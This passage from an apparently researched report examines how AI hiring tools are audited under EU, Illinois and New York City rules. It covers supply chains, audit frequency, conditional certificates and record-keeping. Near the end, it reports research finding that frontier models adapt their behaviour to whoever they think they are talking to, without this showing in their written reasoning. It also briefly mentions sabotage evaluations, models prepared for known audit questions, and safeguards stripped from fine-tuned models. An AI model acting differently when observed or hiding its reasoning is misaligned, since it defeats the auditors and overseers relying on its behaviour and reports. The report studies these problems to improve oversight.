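| The scores reflect what the job requires | Vendor | Instructions, scoring rules, tests against job requirements |
| The tool treated similar applications alike | Vendor | Test results, stored requests and answers |
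| The tool did not select some groups much less often than others | Employer | Applications, scores, cut-off settings and outcomes |
| Recruiters considered the scores but did not follow them blindly | Employer | Records of overruled scores, interviews with recruiters |

The employer's auditor can calculate last year's selection rates from the application records, whatever model produced the scores, so it may not need the developer's help. Schnurr (2026) says something similar in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*: a company can in principle test the finished system's performance without its suppliers, but their information makes it easier to find causes and hidden weaknesses. The employer most needs the developer's information when it wants to know why one group did badly, or whether next year's results will be similar.

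Real supply chains are often longer. The vendor might rent the model through a cloud company and have no contract with the model's developer. Or it might build on a general assistant such as Microsoft's Copilot, which uses a model from OpenAI. If the hiring tool is an agent that looks up applicants' former employers on the web, a search engine also influences the scores. Schnurr notes that the operator of such a service may not know the service is part of a high-risk system, because the connection exists only while the agent is running.

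### When the model changes and the interface does not

A developer can replace a model without changing anything the vendor sees. The hiring tool still sends requests to the same address in the same format and gets back a score from 0 to 100.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an employer's cut-off score is 80 and that 12% of men and 10.2% of women pass with the old model, an impact ratio of 0.85. The developer then switches to a newer model that gives higher scores, and 20% of men and 15% of women pass. A larger share of women now pass, but the impact ratio has fallen to 0.75, below the audit's threshold of 0.80. The vendor's change log is empty, and the employer has not changed its settings. An auditor who relied on those two records would conclude that the tool had not changed.

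The change also undermines much of the earlier evidence. The vendor chose its instructions because they worked well with the old model, and the employer chose its cut-off based on the old scores. Earlier test results and lists of known limitations may no longer apply. The employer's records of who applied and who went forward are still accurate, but the auditor must split them at the date of the change, and the developer may be the only one who knows that date.

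Improving an AI model can make systems that depend on it perform worse. CERRE gives the hypothetical example of a hospital where one AI system estimates the risk of surgery and another uses that estimate to decide when to raise an alarm about a patient. The first system's maker recalibrates it on newer data, making it more accurate for elderly patients. But the alarm system was set up for the old estimates, so it may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. Because the example is hypothetical, it is not evidence of how common such faults are.

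The vendor has some protection if it can reserve a fixed, dated version of the model and its contract requires the developer to give notice before withdrawing that version. It could also rescore the same 500 old applications every night. A sudden shift in the scores would reveal a change that the developer had not announced, though the vendor could miss a small change that affects only a few applicants.

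### What a model developer owes under EU law

EU law places separate duties on the provider of a general-purpose model and the provider of a high-risk system built on it. The duties for models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models already on the market when the duties began. A hiring-tool vendor should therefore receive documents from its model provider well before its own high-risk duties start in December 2027.

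The European Commission's *General FAQ* on these models lists what the developer must give companies that build on them:

- the model's intended tasks and acceptable uses
- its architecture, size, and input and output formats
- the instructions, infrastructure and tools needed to build it into a product
- the type and origin of the training, testing and validation data, and how the developer selected and prepared them

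The developer has to provide this without being asked and keep it up to date. It must also prepare a fuller file, covering matters such as the training process and energy use, which the Commission's AI Office can demand to see. The vendor has no right to that file under this rule. Nothing on the vendor's list would show how the model ranks job applicants. The developer does not need an independent auditor to check that the documents are accurate.

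More duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations qualifies, and the Commission can designate others. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the threshold. It must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

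The Act lets the developer do this evaluation itself. The requirement for outside evaluators comes from the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers may sign to demonstrate compliance. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the relevant appendices, which require signatories to have qualified independent evaluators assess a model for systemic risk and to give them adequate access. That access can include the model's internal signals, its written reasoning and versions with the fewest safeguards.

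Under the code, a developer can skip outside evaluation in two cases: if the model is already proven to be comparably safe, or if the developer cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. Given the shortage of qualified evaluators, the second exception could matter a good deal. A developer that has not signed the code can comply by other means but must justify them to the Commission. Even a thorough evaluation under the code would address systemic risk, so the employer would learn little from it about its own applicants.

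### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

Vendors often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, notes that the AI Act does not address who is then responsible for the model. The European Commission filled this gap with its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not legally binding. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the computing used in the original training. Its duties then cover only the modification.

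Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked* explains that if the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

Few vendors will come close to the threshold. Suppose a vendor fine-tunes a model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) on 50,000 old job applications of about 1,000 word fragments each, or 5 × 10⁷ fragments in total. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each fragment, so this fine-tuning takes about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations. If the original training took 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is a third of that, about 3.3 × 10²⁴, which is roughly 100,000 times more than the fine-tuning used. Yet training on those applications could still lead the model to repeat the employer's past preference for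 men.

The compute threshold sensibly spares thousands of small companies paperwork about models they did not build, but it is a poor guide to whether fine-tuning has changed how a model treats people. The vendor must still meet the high-risk rules for its hiring tool, however little computing it used.

The threshold does not apply to the original developer. Any further training it does, before or after release, is part of the same model's lifecycle, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). Two versions that are legally one model can therefore score the same applicant differently, so an audit report should identify the exact version it covers.

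### When a customer takes on the high-risk duties

A vendor that builds a hiring tool on a general-purpose system becomes the provider of a high-risk system, because it has given the system a high-risk purpose. The employer normally has the lighter duties of a deployer, but the European Commission's *Article 25* page, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, sets out three ways in which it could become the provider instead:

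- It puts its own name or trademark on the hiring tool.
- It makes a substantial modification to the tool.
- It takes a system that was not high-risk, such as a general chatbot, and changes its purpose to a high-risk one.

A modification is substantial if the original conformity assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the high-risk rules or changes the system's purpose. In CERRE's main example, a retailer's personnel department uses an applicant-screening tool to assess existing staff for promotion. The department feeds in attendance records and adds analysis of video recordings. This would probably make the retailer a provider.

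Other cases are harder, such as when an employer lowers the cut-off through the vendor's settings page, recruiters ask the office chatbot to summarise CVs and then to compare candidates, or the vendor switches to a newer foundation model. Whether this last change is substantial depends partly on what the vendor planned for in its original assessment, so vendors have a reason to describe future changes broadly. Broad descriptions avoid repeated assessments for harmless updates, but they could also let a vendor make a large change without a new assessment.

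When the employer becomes the provider, the vendor is no longer the provider of that particular system but must help the employer. Under the amended article, this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. The vendor does not have this duty if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. The maker of a general chatbot could therefore forbid its use in hiring, and this rule would not require it to help an employer that ignored the ban.

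Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The amended text expressly includes suppliers of AI models. In March, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* that the European Parliament's negotiators wanted to extend cooperation duties to model developers and make breaches punishable.

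Such an agreement could cover most of the developer's rows in the table above. Schnurr suggests that suppliers share what they know about risks, data quality, performance, weaknesses, and incidents in other customers' products. Logs are a particular problem because a vendor that uses a model through an API usually cannot see the developer's records. Suppliers could publish routine facts, share test results in confidence, and show the most sensitive material only to a regulator or a trusted third party, such as an independent auditor.

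If the vendor has no contract with the developer, Schnurr would have the developer pass information to the cloud company, which would pass it on to the vendor. This is more practical than asking every vendor to track down every supplier, but a warning can get lost at any step. He would also limit the legal duty to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system. That would protect companies that cannot know where their products end up, but it would also suit large technology suppliers. CERRE discloses that Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that gave support or input to this series of papers.

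### Illinois and New York City

Illinois places audit duties on large model developers, while New York City places them on the employer that uses the hiring tool.

In Illinois, the original developer is not responsible for a version that an unrelated company has modified. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) treats the modifying company as a frontier developer only if that company itself meets the definition for the modified version. The 10²⁶ threshold includes both the original training and later modifications, so one could argue that even light fine-tuning of a frontier model meets it. But the audit duty applies only above $500 million in annual revenue, and most hiring-tool vendors earn far less. A small company could therefore remove a frontier model's safeguards and offer the result to others without anyone having to audit that version.

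New York City holds the employer, which can see the tool's results, responsible for the audit, even if the vendor commissions it. An employer that has already used the tool can rely on an audit based on other employers' data only if it contributed its own. This restriction is sensible because employers set different cut-offs. The weakness is that an employer can stop using a tool but usually cannot fix it, and it may struggle to get evidence from a vendor that has no audit duty of its own.

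Even together, the two audits need not establish whether the model is suitable for reading job applications.

### Relying on someone else's audit

Accountants have dealt with a similar problem for decades. A company may hire a payroll firm, which stores its data with a cloud provider. The payroll firm's auditor writes a service-organisation report, such as a SOC 2 report, that the firm can give to all its customers. The auditor can treat the cloud provider in one of two ways.

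Under the inclusive method, the auditor also examines the cloud provider's relevant controls, and the report covers both companies. The cloud provider has to cooperate and make a written statement about its controls. Under the carve-out method, the auditor leaves those controls out. The report identifies the excluded service, lists the controls that the payroll firm expects the cloud provider to have, and describes how the firm monitors the provider. Either kind of report can also list what the customer must do for the system to work as described.

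An inclusive audit of the hiring tool would give the employer a single report on both the vendor and the relevant parts of the developer's work. The auditor could find unannounced changes by comparing the vendor's test dates with the developer's release records. But a developer could not offer this to every customer. If 10,000 customers each sent an auditor who needed five days of staff time, the developer would need more than 200 full-time employees to answer their questions (assuming 220 working days a year). The method is realistic for a very large customer, or where one company owns both the model and the product.

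For most vendors, a carve-out is more practical. The developer would commission one audit for all its customers, and the vendor's auditor would read that report instead of repeating the work. The carve-out in the hiring tool's audit might look like this:

| Company | What the audit report assumes or requires |
|---|---|
| Developer (not examined) | Gives 30 days' notice before changing the model version; reports faults that could affect the reading of applications; does not train on applicants' data |
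| Vendor (examined) | Rescores a fixed set of applications every night; reads the developer's audit report and follows up any problems; passes on warnings to employers |
| Employer (must do itself) | Keeps the cut-off between 60 and 85, the range the vendor tested; uses the tool only for the listed jobs; keeps records of scores and decisions; checks its own selection rates |

The employer's column is easy to overlook, but the employer's choices can make the audit meaningless. If an employer sets the cut-off at 95, it is outside the tested range, and the vendor's clean report no longer supports its use of the tool. Someone also has to confirm that the developer does what the report assumes. Otherwise the vendor may rely on the developer to announce changes while the developer expects its customers to test for them.

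Before relying on the developer's report, the vendor's auditor should check that it covers the right model version, a matching period and the controls on the list. The report is most likely to fall short on the controls, because neither an Illinois audit nor an evaluation under the EU code has to establish that the developer notifies customers of changes or keeps accurate records of its training data. The auditor of a hiring tool needs a report closer to Mökander and colleagues' model audit, combined with a check of how the developer releases new versions. None of the laws discussed here requires such a report. Until developers provide one voluntarily, the auditor will have to rely on the developer's own documents and on tests of the finished tool.

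### Open-weight models

A vendor can also download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its trained parameters, and run it on the vendor's own computers. The vendor's copy stays the same until the vendor replaces it, which solves the problem of silent changes. The auditor can confirm that the file has not changed, run any test on it and inspect its internals without asking the developer. The vendor also keeps all the logs.

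The auditor still cannot learn from the file how the developer chose the training data or which faults it knew about. The developer may not know that the vendor exists, and may have lost interest in the model or closed down.

An inclusive audit can therefore cover the model, but seldom the company that made it. A carve-out is worse, because it would list controls that the vendor expects from a company that has promised it nothing. For example, the list might assume that the developer will warn users about faults, but the vendor has no contract to enforce this and may not be on any mailing list. The vendor should instead treat the model as its own component and include it in its own audit. It would then have to test the model, watch for published faults and decide when to replace it. It should also state what nobody could verify, such as the origin of the training data.

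Under EU law, the developer of a free and open-source model may be exempt from preparing documentation for the authorities and for companies that build on the model, according to the European Commission. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption applies only if the licence lets anyone use, change and share the model free of charge and the developer publishes information about the model's architecture and use, not just its weights. Models with systemic risk do not qualify.

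The exemption in Article 25 is narrower. It frees suppliers of open-source tools and components from the written agreement with the provider of a high-risk system, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. Read literally, the article requires a vendor that downloads an open-source general-purpose model for a hiring tool to have an agreement with the model's developer, even where the developer is exempt from preparing the documentation. That seems impractical for a model downloaded anonymously thousands of times. Under Schnurr's reading, the duty would apply only where there is a direct contract, which is workable but leaves vendors without one no right to the developer's help.

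A developer can also explicitly exclude its model from the EU market. If it doesn't, it remains responsible for the model when others build it into products for that market, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Under the Commission's guidelines, a vendor that uses an excluded model in a product for the EU takes on the model duties itself, so it should read the licence before downloading a model.

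Modified copies are even harder to trace. People retrain open models and upload the results to public platforms, where others modify them again. The vendor might use a version that three people have altered, none of whom used enough computing power to become a provider under the EU guidelines. The platform could in principle record who changed what and pass on warnings, but CERRE (2025) observes that the AI Act "barely contemplates" such intermediaries. Unless the vendor can reconstruct the model's history, its auditor can test how that version behaves but cannot confirm where it came from.

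## How often audits are done and when findings expire

A hiring tool can change the week after an auditor examines it. The vendor may rewrite its instructions, the developer may replace the model, and the employer may move the cut-off. Most audit rules nevertheless set a fixed interval between audits, usually a year.

### Fixed intervals

| Scheme | Interval or maximum life | Changes in between |
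|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly audit from 2028 | Developer reports on each new or substantially modified model; no extra audit |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employer must stop using a tool one year after its last bias audit | No rule on updates to the tool |
| EU Digital Services Act | Audit at least once a year | Platform assesses risky new functions before launch; no extra audit |
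| ISO/IEC 42001 | Three-year certificate with yearly surveillance audits | Company tells the certifier about changes that could affect its certification |
| EU AI Act certificates | Up to four years for listed uses such as biometrics; up to five for AI in regulated products | New assessment after a substantial modification |
| AIUC-1 | 12-month certificate with technical tests at least every three months | The next quarterly test may reveal them |

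A yearly audit can still rest on old evidence. The act passed by the Illinois General Assembly requires a large developer to "annually retain" an auditor but sets no deadline for finishing the audit. If the work takes six months and the developer uses its full 30 days to publish the report, the report will describe the model as it was seven months earlier.

In New York City, when an audit expires depends on the date of the audit, not the age of its data. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023) gives the example of an employer that has used a tool for three years and may base its next audit on all three years of records. Suppose the tool passed 10% of men throughout, but passed 9% of women until an update three months ago and 7% since. If applications arrived evenly, the impact ratio would be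 0.88 over the three years but 0.70 since the update. A new audit using all three years of records would mostly describe the tool as it was before the update.

An ISO surveillance audit is smaller than the original audit. The certifier looks at part of the management system, along with complaints, internal audits and whether earlier faults have been corrected. Certifiers also expect organisations to report changes during the three years. For example, AACI's *Changes that affect the certificate* requires healthcare organisations certified by AACI to report changes, and AACI then reviews their nature and impact.

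The EU's four- and five-year terms are maximums, according to the European Commission's *Article 44* page, and a provider can extend a certificate only after a re-assessment. The provider must also tell the notified body about planned changes that could affect compliance, and the body decides whether those changes need a new assessment. The hiring-tool vendor assesses its own product, so it has no certificate that could expire. It has to repeat its assessment only after a substantial modification. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules but didn't change this duty to reassess.

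### Quarterly tests for AI agents

AIUC-1 has the shortest routine interval in the table. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body that lets certified companies display the AIUC-1 mark in its public registry, describes an annual review of controls and quarterly red-teaming, in which testers try to make the agent misbehave. Fin, which sells customer-service agents, adds in *AIUC-1 Certification* that the certificate stays valid only if the tests continue. It also lists agents that score job candidates among the systems that can qualify, so the hiring-tool vendor could apply.

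CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists controls that require outside testers to look for harmful outputs, including biased and deceptive ones, and for answers outside the agent's intended scope. These tests might catch a tool that insults applicants, but they don't replace calculating selection rates from an employer's own records.

A valid certificate does not guarantee good recent test results. Zeltser warns in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, and he advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results and the model versions covered. Fin makes testing a condition of the certificate but does not say what results would cause an agent to lose it. Buyers should also check which edition of the standard the auditor used, because the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) revises it every quarter.

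AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Zeltser compares this arrangement with the credit-rating agencies before 2008. The company's founders reply that they would lose money on claims if they certified bad agents. This is a real incentive, but it is weaker for harms that never lead to a claim.

### Calendar, event and continuous checks

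Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check each part of a company about as often as that part changes. They distinguish periodic reviews, reviews triggered by events, and continuous automated monitoring.

| What may change | Suitable check | In the hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, safety culture, security, procedures for handling incidents | Calendar: every six or 12 months | Who answers complaints at the vendor, and whether anyone acts on them |
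| New model, further training, new release, serious incident | Event: a review of the decision and the safeguards | The vendor switches to a new foundation model |
| Instructions, filters, other settings, users' behaviour | Continuous: automatic logs and alerts | The employer moves its cut-off |

Audits on a fixed schedule are easy to enforce because anyone can tell when one is late. They suit governance, which rarely changes completely within a month and takes weeks of interviews to assess. However, a company knows when the audit is coming and can tidy up beforehand.

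Reviews triggered by events focus effort on the times when risk changes, but they depend on someone noticing and reporting the event. In Illinois, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. But the auditor doesn't have to return early, so the incident might not be examined until the next yearly audit.

Continuous monitoring can catch a changed setting within hours, but it can also produce many false alarms. Suppose an employer has 300 applicants a month, half of them women, and a fair tool passes 10% of each sex on average. Chance alone will put one sex's impact ratio below 0.80 in about half of all months. An alarm set at 0.80 would go off so often that people would ignore it. Rescoring a fixed set of 500 old applications every night avoids most of this noise because the applicants don't change.

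Monitoring also can't replace an auditor who asks why something changed. An alert can show that the cut-off moved from 70 to 85, but the auditor would have to ask the recruiters whether they had considered the effect on women.

### How much of the year an audit covers

A simple model gives a rough idea of how quickly findings go out of date. It is an illustration, not an estimate for any real company. Suppose changes to the system arrive at random, on average *c* times a year, and an auditor examines the live version every *T* years. The chance that no change has arrived by time *t* after an audit is e^(−ct). Averaging this over the whole interval gives the share of time for which the audited version is the one in use:

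share = (1 − e^(−cT)) / (cT)

With six changes a year and yearly audits, cT is 6 and the share is about 17%. With quarterly audits, cT is 1.5 and the share is about 52%.

| Changes per year | Yearly audits | Quarterly audits | Monthly audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43% | 79% | 92% |
| 6 | 17% | 52% | 79% |
| 12 | 8% | 32% | 63% |
| 52 | 2% | 8% | 23% |

The formula assumes that changes are independent of each other and of the audit dates, that their average rate is constant, that an old version never comes back, and that an audit takes no time. The last assumption inflates the shares the most. At six changes a year, if the auditor needs two months to report on a version, there is only a 37% chance that this version is still live when the report arrives. The shares then fall to about 6% with yearly audits and 19% with quarterly ones.

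Releases are also less random in practice than in the model. If a change came exactly every two months, a yearly audit right after a change would cover 17% of the year, but an audit halfway between two changes would cover only 8%. A company that knows its release dates can get longer coverage for the same fee by scheduling the audit right after a release. It could also schedule the audit for a version it is about to replace.

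The model counts days rather than people, so it would understate the value of an audit done just before an employer's busiest hiring season. It also treats a finding as worthless after any change, even though a vendor's correction of a spelling mistake on the results page doesn't affect last month's impact ratios. Suppose only one change in six could alter the audit's conclusion. Such changes would then average one a year, and yearly audits would cover 63% of the time and quarterly audits 88%. In this example, deciding which changes matter makes more difference than quadrupling the number of audits.

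### Certificates that lapse when conditions change

An auditor can also state the conditions a finding depends on and let the finding expire when one of them no longer holds. Brundage and colleagues call this live certification. Each certificate would specify the model version, the safety settings and how users access the system, and would define which changes require a new review. After such a change, the certifier would flag or downgrade the certificate until someone had reviewed the change.

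The hiring tool's certificate might carry these conditions (the numbers are invented):

| Condition | Who checks | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The foundation model is the version named in the report | Vendor, from the developer's notices | Certifier suspends the certificate until the auditor has tested the new version |
| At least 490 of 500 reference applications get the same decision as at the audit | Automatic nightly test | Auditor investigates within ten days |
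| The cut-off stays between 60 and 85 | Employer, from its settings log | Certificate does not apply to that employer |
| The employer uses the tool only for the listed jobs | Employer | Certificate does not apply to the other jobs |

Brundage and colleagues point to similar practices in other industries. In information security, certified organisations must keep their controls working throughout the certification period. In aviation, a company whose activities have changed so that it no longer meets the requirements must apply to amend its approval. The EU AI Act has a weaker version. A notified body that finds a system no longer compliant must restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate, unless the provider corrects the fault by a deadline. The provider can appeal. These rules protect companies from hasty decisions, but they depend on the notified body discovering the fault.

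The main weakness of a conditional certificate is that the company with the most to lose is usually the first to learn that a condition has failed. Brundage and colleagues want companies to warn auditors of upcoming changes, and argue that companies benefit from monitoring because it shows them when performance drops by accident. That argument holds for accidents but is weaker for a deliberate switch to a cheaper model, so at least one check should run where the company cannot turn it off.

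Buyers also need a way to find out that a certificate has lapsed or been suspended. A badge on the vendor's website won't show this unless it links to a register that the certifier keeps up to date.

Suspending certificates too readily causes a different problem. If the hiring tool changed six times a year and each change suspended its certificate for two weeks, the tool would have no valid certificate for 12 weeks of the year. Employers would stop using it or, more probably, learn to ignore suspensions. Brundage and colleagues therefore warn auditors against overreacting.

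### Which changes are material

Nobody has settled which changes to an AI system should make an audit finding expire. Accountants often start with a percentage of profit when deciding whether an error is material. Brundage and colleagues note that AI auditors have no agreed equivalent, such as a specific increase in a model's abilities.

In Illinois, the developer largely decides for itself when a model has been "substantially modified" enough to need a new public report, as it does with the rest of its safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer makes that decision, but a developer could set a high threshold and then truthfully report that its changes had not reached it.

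The EU's definition depends on whether the provider foresaw the change and whether the change affects compliance or purpose. This leaves less to the company's choice but is hard to apply. In June 2026, CERRE reported that the EU's AI Office was still developing guidelines on it. For systems that continue to learn in use, the Act also excludes changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment. That is reasonable for a tool that updates itself within tested limits, but how well the exclusion works depends on the quality of the tests.

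Technical triggers for a new review are easier to verify, but the amount of computing spent on a change, which the EU uses in its threshold for fine-tuning, is a poor guide to the change's effects. A rule based on new version numbers would cause many pointless reviews.

Measuring the effect of a change is better in principle. The auditor would rerun a fixed set of tests and treat the change as material if the results moved by more than an agreed amount. This works fairly well for the hiring tool because the important results are decisions about applicants. For a frontier model, the tests would have to cover the ability that changed, because a small update could leave every general score the same and still make the model noticeably better at one step in building a weapon.

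Any such test should compare the live system with the last audited version, not with the version just before it. Suppose the rule treats a fall of 0.05 in the impact ratio for women as material, and five updates each lower the ratio by 0.02. If each update is compared only with the previous version, none triggers a review, even though the ratio has fallen from 0.88 to 0.78.

The best rule for the hiring tool is probably to require a review whenever it gets a new foundation model or a new purpose, and after any other change that moves its results too far from those at the last audit. Frontier developers could use the same kind of rule, but this would first require agreement on the tests.

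### The costs of frequent audits

More frequent audits cost more but may not be any deeper. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that four limited-assurance audits of a frontier developer would cost $1.2 million to $2.4 million a year. One moderate-assurance audit would cost about the same. Four limited audits would catch more changes, but each could miss the same gap between the company's documents and what its staff do. One deep audit a year, with narrow reviews of major releases, looks like better value for most frontier developers than four shallow audits.

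Automation could make repeated checks cheaper. Brundage and colleagues caution that auditors may need to spend more on computing as the risks grow, which could cancel out the savings.

Each audit may also show outsiders unreleased models, security documents and training methods, and an auditor with several clients could carry information from one to another. Repeated audits can make test questions less useful, because a developer that can see the questions in one audit can prepare its model for the next. Brundage and colleagues propose secure test environments that the auditee cannot observe, which would make repeated audits safer but raise the initial cost.

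Frequent renewals may encourage superficial work. An auditor on a quarterly schedule has only weeks to resolve a dispute before the next round begins, and may find it easier to reuse last quarter's answers. Zeltser notes that promises of "fast and easy" audits have threatened the credibility of SOC reports.

These costs are much lower for hiring tools. Once an auditor has written the program that calculates selection rates, running it every month costs little. The expensive parts, such as interviewing recruiters and comparing records with original applications, can remain yearly unless the monthly figures change.

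### Auditors and the 2026 release schedule

Outside auditors did not keep pace with frontier model releases in 2026. The Illinois audits and those promised in the White House accord start too late to have covered that year's models at release. Some developers invited outside evaluators to test particular models, but such tests are rarely audits of the company.

METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report, one of the earliest frontier audits, shows how far audits can lag behind model releases, even with a willing company and a capable auditor. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the main model in the report, in May 2025 and its successor, Opus 4.1, in August, but the report didn't appear until October. Its argument was still of some use because the two models were closely related, but readers had to judge for themselves how much of it applied to Opus 4.1.

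Audit methods also go out of date. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports on research published in August 2026 by the non-profit lab Transluce, which found that frontier models adapt their behaviour to the person they believe they are talking to, although the effects were small on average. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that this is no longer visible in newer models. An auditor who still relied on the written reasoning to detect the behaviour would find nothing and might wrongly conclude that it had stopped.

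Hiring more auditors would help, but the number needed may be large. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise to match every role in the development team. If he is right, a developer that wants a full review of each release would need something like a second, independent staff available all year. Embedded evaluators could at least start work before a release, since they would not have to relearn the company's systems each time.

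*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers hold a trial audit before Illinois law requires one. A trial would show how long an audit takes and how many times the model changes before the auditor finishes.

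## What records are kept, and for how long

An auditor who comes once a year can examine only what the company has kept since the last visit. Under the EU AI Act, a hiring-tool vendor will have to keep its technical documentation for ten years, but it may be allowed to delete the log of the tool's decisions after six months.

### Four kinds of record

Technical documentation describes what a system is for, how it works and how its maker tested it. An audit log is an automatic, time-stamped record of what the system did and who changed it. Decision records explain why people made choices such as releasing a new version. The auditor adds a report and working papers, which record the tests done, the evidence seen and the reasons for the conclusion.

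| Record | Who makes it | In the hiring example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Vendor and model developer | Purpose, design, test results and known limits of version 3 | May describe an earlier version of the tool |
| Audit log | Software, automatically | Each score, the settings behind it and the recruiter's response | Contains no reasons for people's choices |
| Decision records | Managers and staff | Minutes of the meeting that set the cut-off | Authors can leave out doubts or write them up afterwards |
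| Report and working papers | Auditor | Signed conclusion, calculations, interview notes | Cover only what the auditor examined |

An auditor often needs several of these records to explain one result. Suppose fewer women pass the screen from June onwards. The log shows that the vendor changed the tool's instructions on 3 June, but the technical documentation still contains the old ones. An email shows that a product manager approved the change after a test on 50 applications. The auditor should note this email in the working papers, because otherwise someone reviewing the audit later cannot tell whether the auditor looked for the cause.

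### What a log entry should contain

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft international standard on logging, lists the usual parts of a log entry: a time, a source, a type of event, the data and a level of importance. An entry for the hiring tool needs more specific fields.

| Field | Example | Audit question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number | 48,213 | Are any entries missing? |
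| Time | 3 June 2026, 14:07:22 UTC | Does this decision fall within the audit period? |
| Model version | The developer's exact, dated version name | Did the model that the auditor tested make this decision? |
| Version of instructions and scoring rules | 3.4 | Did a change by the vendor move the scores? |
| Cut-off in force | 80 | Did the employer's setting cause the rejection? |
| Input reference | A code for the stored application | What did the tool read, and would it give the same score again? |
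| Output | Score 76, below cut-off, with the tool's reasons | Did the tool select some groups less often, or treat similar applications differently? |
| Human action | Recruiter 12 opened the application on 4 June and left the result unchanged | Did a person consider the case? |

The log entry refers to the application instead of copying it, so the employer can later delete the application and keep the entry. Applicants' sex and ethnicity belong in a separate file that neither the recruiters nor the tool can access. The auditor can match that file to the log using the applicants' codes. If the tool is an agent that searches the web, the log also needs a copy of what the agent found, since a web page may change by the next day.

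If the software writes "reviewed" in the human action field whenever a recruiter opens a page, an automatic rejection will look like a considered decision. Recording how long the page was open and whether the recruiter changed anything would be better evidence of human review.

The ISO/IEC draft also requires the technical documentation to explain which events the system logs and why, how long the company keeps the entries, and what happens if the log runs out of space. The last point matters for an audit because a full log might overwrite its oldest entries, or the tool might go on scoring applicants without recording them. According to the draft, developers cannot fully know what is worth logging until a system is running, so the vendor should revise its list of fields after the first audit shows what is missing.

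### The unfinished logging standards

The international standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, is not yet final. National standards bodies voted on the 2025 draft between November 2025 and February 2026. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reports that it had reached the final-draft stage by early June. A European list of standards still showed it as a final draft in early December.

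The European standards body CEN is writing a companion standard, *AI trustworthiness framework*, to fit the EU AI Act. It went out for comment on 28 May 2026, and CEN plans to publish the finished version on 30 May 2027. That would leave the vendor about six months before the high-risk rules apply to hiring tools. Once the EU officially recognises the standard, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The vendor will probably have to build its logging before it knows exactly what the standard will require.

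The CEN draft could require providers to keep logs much longer. If a system could cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. The draft counts interference with fundamental rights as harm, even if the person affected does not know about it. An applicant whom a hiring tool rejects because of her sex will seldom find out, and if she does, someone else will already have the job. On a strict reading, six months would be far too short, but the vendor could argue that the harm is not irreversible because compensation can put it right.

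### How long the rules require

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19* gives the wording of the provider's duty to keep logs, and the appliedAI Institute describes the matching duty for deployers. The table compares the retention periods for these logs with those in the two US state laws and in financial auditing.

| Rule | Who must act | Record | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Provider | Automatic log of events | No retention period, but the system must be able to log throughout its lifetime |
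| EU AI Act, Article 18 | Provider | Technical documentation, quality-management documents, declaration of conformity | 10 years after the system goes on the market or into service |
| EU AI Act, Article 19 | Provider | Logs under its control | A period suited to the system's purpose, at least 6 months |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(6) | Deployer | Logs under its control | A period suited to the system's purpose, at least 6 months |
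| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developer | Unredacted audit report | As long as a frontier model is deployed, plus 5 years |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developer | Information removed from published documents | 5 years |
| California AB 1405 | Auditor | Audit report and the documents that show the basis of its results | 10 years |
| US financial-audit rules | Auditor of a public company | Working papers | 7 years |

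Article 12 requires a tool to be able to log for as long as it is in use, but not every entry must be kept that long. A guide to the Act by Flux Point Studios, a software vendor, gives the European retention periods as ten years for documentation and six months for logs. The description of the hiring tool may therefore be kept nine and a half years longer than the record of what the tool did.

The words "under its control" create another gap. Agent Liability EU, a website about the Act, points out that many providers host the logs on their own systems. An employer without access to those logs cannot keep them, so its contract should require the provider to hand over a copy before deleting any.

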